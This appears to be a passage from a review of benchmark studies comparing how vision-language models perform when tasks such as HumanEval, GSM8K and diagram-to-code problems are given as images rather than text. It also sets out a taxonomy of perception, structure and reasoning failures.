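In *Reading, Not Thinking*, Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026) gave seven models the same tasks as text and as images, using seven datasets. They rendered HumanEval, the school maths problems of GSM8K, and three sets of multiple-choice questions (MMLU, ARC and GPQA) as black text on a white background. For the other two datasets, they used images of real research papers and Wikipedia pages. The models were GPT-5.2, which is proprietary, and six open models with between 7 and 32 billion parameters.

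The models received the tasks in five ways:

- as text;
- as an image that also contains the instruction;
- as an image, with the instruction as text;
- as an image, with a request to copy out the text and then solve the task in the same answer;
- in two steps, where the model first copies out the text and then solves the task from its own copy, without the image.

The two-step version separates reading from the rest of the task. If a model fails when given the image but succeeds when given its own copy of the text, it must have read the words well enough. The table shows pass@1 on HumanEval.

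| Model | Text | Image | Image, instruction as text | Copy and solve | Two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 71.3 | 98.2 | 100.0 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 90.2 | 89.0 | 90.2 | 84.8 | 86.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 76.2 | 82.9 | 82.9 | 85.4 | 87.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 69.5 | 86.0 | 22.6 | 84.8 | 82.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 59.2 | 65.2 | 83.5 | 52.4 | 64.0 |
| InternVL3-8B | 56.7 | 45.1 | 72.0 | 71.3 | 78.1 |
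| Pixtral 12B | 39.0 | 47.6 | 79.3 | 52.4 | 0.0 |

Four of the seven models did better with the image than with the text, and GPT-5.2 solved every problem both ways. The paper marks none of the differences between the text and image scores as statistically significant, and each score comes from a single attempt at each of 164 problems. Still, these results show no sign that programming gets harder when the specification is a clean picture of text. However, a model may recognise some of these well-known problems from the function's name alone, which could hide a weakness in reading the image.

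Moving the instruction changed scores more than replacing text with an image did. GPT-5.2 lost 29 points when the instruction was outside the image, although the function was the same. Qwen2.5-VL-32B's score almost collapsed, while Pixtral scored twice as high as it had on text. Many of these failures probably have little to do with vision or programming ability. Of the HumanEval errors that Sun and colleagues classified, 36% were incomplete answers and 25% were correct answers in the wrong format.

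### Short answers to images

Some of the open models lost far more on GSM8K. The last column of this table comes from a separate run in which the image also included an instruction to think step by step.

| Model | Text | Image | Two steps | Image, "think step by step" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95.8 | 96.5 | 68.2 | not tested |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 95.3 | 95.3 | 94.5 | 95.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 95.1 | 94.9 | 96.1 | 95.1 |
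| Qwen3-VL-8B | 93.6 | 30.7 | 94.8 | 87.0 |
| InternVL3-8B | 78.0 | 42.5 | 87.9 | 70.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 19.5 | 24.8 | 20.2 | 40.4 |
| Pixtral 12B | 3.8 | 8.1 | 55.1 | 73.2 |

The gap is clearest for Qwen3-VL-8B, which solved 31% of the problems from images but 95% from its own transcriptions of those images, so it could read the problems. Its answers averaged 617 characters for text and only 32 for images. In one problem, a hiker has covered 6 miles of a 12-mile trail in two hours and needs to find the speed for the rest that would bring the overall average to 4 miles an hour. The model wrote only "12" when given the image, but when given the text it worked out that one hour was left for the last 6 miles and answered 6.

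Sun and colleagues conclude that images lead models to reason less, and that this contributes more to the gap than poor perception does. This fits the results for Qwen3-VL-8B, where most of the loss disappeared when the image included an instruction to think step by step. It fits InternVL3-8B less well, because that model's score fell by 35 points even though its answers were slightly longer for images than for text (142 words against 131). Models also gave short answers to problems presented as text. Pixtral solved only 4% of these, perhaps because the prompt said to put only the final answer between the answer tags, and some models responded by leaving out their working.

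Training removed most of the gap. The researchers collected Qwen3-VL-8B's own correct solutions to text problems, paired each one with an image of its problem, and trained the model on about 7,000 such pairs. Its score on images rose from 30.7% to 92.7%, while its score on text stayed about the same. This worked with the vision encoder frozen, which suggests that the language model needed to change how it responded to images, not that the model needed to perceive them better. However, training only the vision encoder also raised the score to 85.3%, so it remains unclear which part caused the gap. On HumanEval, where Qwen3-VL-8B had no gap between text and images, its score on images stayed about the same after training.

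GPT-5.2 had little to gain from such training. With the instruction inside the image, its score was within 1.5 points of its text score on all five rendered benchmarks, and it lost 3.5 points on the Wikipedia pages. On research papers it did much better, scoring 77% with images and 52% with text. Something may have gone wrong with the text version, because GPT-5.2 also scored 71% when the researchers rendered the papers' plain text, without the page layout that would usually explain such a gain.

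Font choice changed accuracy by as much as 38 points. On average, a font imitating handwriting lowered accuracy, while white text on black and a typewriter-style font did not. In a separate check, two models copied out the handwriting-style text with word error rates of only 1% to 6%, and problems with more copying errors were not significantly more likely to be answered wrongly. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that a misread digit or operator could still matter. Benchmark designers usually render all their items in one style, so a low score may partly reflect that style.

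When text is rendered as an image, its words stay in reading order, so a model that copies them out has everything it needs. But copying the words out of a flowchart would give it the contents of the boxes without the arrows. The small gap for GPT-5.2 is therefore good evidence about labels and error messages, and almost none about layouts or connections. Code-Vision comes closer to testing those by comparing flowcharts with Mermaid text, and the strongest models of 2024 did about equally well with both.

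### Adding a picture to the text

*PRODUCTWEBBENCH* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether screenshots help models change or build websites from a written specification. A simulated user revealed the requirements in stages, and after each round of edits the model received a text report of the checks that failed. In half of the paired runs, it could also receive a screenshot of the current page.

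Across nine models and 3,558 pairs of runs on the same tasks, the screenshots changed the mean score by −0.0007 on a scale from 0 to 1. The score combines completed stages and passed checks, and deducts points for breaking something that worked. The uncertainty interval runs from −0.0064 to 0.0050, so even a benefit of 0.01 is unlikely. Scores on user experience tasks rose slightly, by 0.014, but a broader measure of whether the rest of the site stayed intact got slightly worse.

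Wu and colleagues suggest that the main obstacle is knowing which existing behaviour a change must preserve, which a screenshot of the current page doesn't show. They did not test this directly, but adding an instruction not to break unrelated parts raised the share of passed checks by 7.8 points. Another likely reason is that the text report already named the failures, and many of the checks concern the page's text and structure. The screenshots were feedback on the model's work, not the specification, so the result doesn't show that words can replace a design image. Inspecting its own output can still help a model, as the GPT-4o agent on VisEditBench matched chart styles much better when it could see its charts.

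The flowchart study by Toi and colleagues seems to show the opposite, since GPT-4o solved more problems when a flowchart accompanied the problem statement. But those flowcharts came from correct solutions, so a fair comparison would need to give the same hint in words. A survey by Zhang and colleagues cites the study among work that examines whether a diagram is necessary to produce the code. GPT-4o could solve most of these problems without a flowchart, so for those it wasn't necessary.

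GPT-4o may not always have made full use of the charts. When the charts left out the innermost steps, accuracy rose from 75.1% to 81.9% if the prompt included a worked example of another flowchart and its code. The example contained no information about the new problem, so it may have helped by showing the model how to use a partial chart. But two examples helped less than one (79.5%), and with only 132 problems, these differences could be noise.

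### Humanity's First Exam

Newer tests suggest that perception is a major problem with other kinds of picture, although the results for rendered text suggest it is a minor one. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. A model judge attributed 73% of the wrong answers to visual perception, and a second judge attributed 72%. The first judge attributed 31% of all wrong answers to misjudging a position, direction or path in an image, and 23% to miscounting.

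Images accompany 58% of the questions, so most errors would fall on questions with images even if they were spread evenly. The two weakest models also produced a third of the wrong answers, while the five best, which were right about 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, produced only 9%.

The benchmark's main score is stricter than that. Its questions come in groups of four close variants, and the score is the chance that a model answers all four correctly in four tries each. For one question, if c of n sampled answers are correct, the chance that four tries all succeed is

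C(c, 4) / C(n, 4).

A model that is right in five of six samples has a pass@1 of 0.83, but the chance that four samples drawn from those six are all correct is 5/15, or 0.33. A group's score is the product of the results for its four questions. By this measure, the nine best models scored 83% to 97% on groups without images and 64% to 89% on groups with them.

Extra reasoning closed little of this gap. When Kelly and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high, its score on maths and rule-following rose from 55.1% to 97.5%, but its vision score rose only from 66.8% to 69.9%. This is the best evidence that many of the remaining visual errors are different from Qwen3-VL-8B's failure to show its working. More reasoning can correct an arithmetic slip, but it helps less if the model has counted four keys where there are five.

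The questions with images differ from those without, so the comparison still doesn't hold the task fixed. Kelly and colleagues also kept only questions that at least one model in a test panel had failed, so the benchmark overstates how often models fail at everyday tasks. The models had no tools, and some might have counted better if they could have cropped the picture. The newest results are also less one-sided than the 73% suggests. GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model, scored 90.2% on vision and 88.9% on reasoning and language.

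Even rare reading errors matter when a model has to turn a whole picture into code. If a model reads each of a chart's 40 labels and marks correctly 99% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will read all 40 correctly in only about 67% of charts.

Two other benchmarks from late 2026 found similar weaknesses. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), which tests intuitive judgements about scenes, sorted 8,573 failures by 24 models and attributed 53% to perception, 41% to inferring something the picture doesn't show directly, and only 5% to abstract reasoning. Before the researchers added GPT-6 Astra to *HumanSightBench* (2026), all eight models failed the same 62% of counting items in every run. They also all failed the same 37% of text-recognition items, so models still struggle to read text that is harder to make out than black letters on white.

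### Reading, seeing structure and reasoning

These experiments suggest that researchers can find out why a model failed at a picture task by describing more and more of the picture in words and seeing when the model succeeds.

| Cause of the failure | Example | What should fix it |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | The model takes an axis label of 50 for 60 | A copy of the text in the picture |
| Seeing structure | It attaches an arrow to the wrong box | A plain description of positions and connections |
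| Reasoning | It sees everything correctly but infers the wrong rule | An explanation of the rule, or more time to think |

In 2024, small open models did poorly in large part because they struggled to read the text in images. LLaVA 1.6-7B improved sharply on Design2Code when the prompt included the page's text, but GPT-4o did not. Strong models now lose little accuracy when they have to read clean, reasonably large text from an image, though tiny labels and distorted text probably still cause errors.

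Reversed arrows, missing connections, misplaced page elements and most wrong bar heights are failures to see structure. The best models of 2024 could already handle simple flowcharts, so the difficulty seems to be with crowded pictures and exact positions. Most of the errors in *Humanity's First Exam* are of this type, and extra thinking reduces them the least.

Faulty reasoning explains the cases where a model copies a diagram's contents correctly but still gets the rule wrong, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet did on HumanEval-V. Qwen3-VL-8B's short answers were also a reasoning failure, because the model gave them without reasoning at all. Longer reasoning should help in both cases.

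Some failures don't fit the table. A model may not know what a button should do because the specification is incomplete, or it may read the page correctly and still break another part of the website. The flagship models of late 2026 are most likely to do worse with a picture than with text when they have to read structure, but this inference comes from tests that ask questions about pictures, not from tests of generated code. A direct test would give these models the same crowded diagrams as images and as plain lists of positions and connections, then run the resulting programs.
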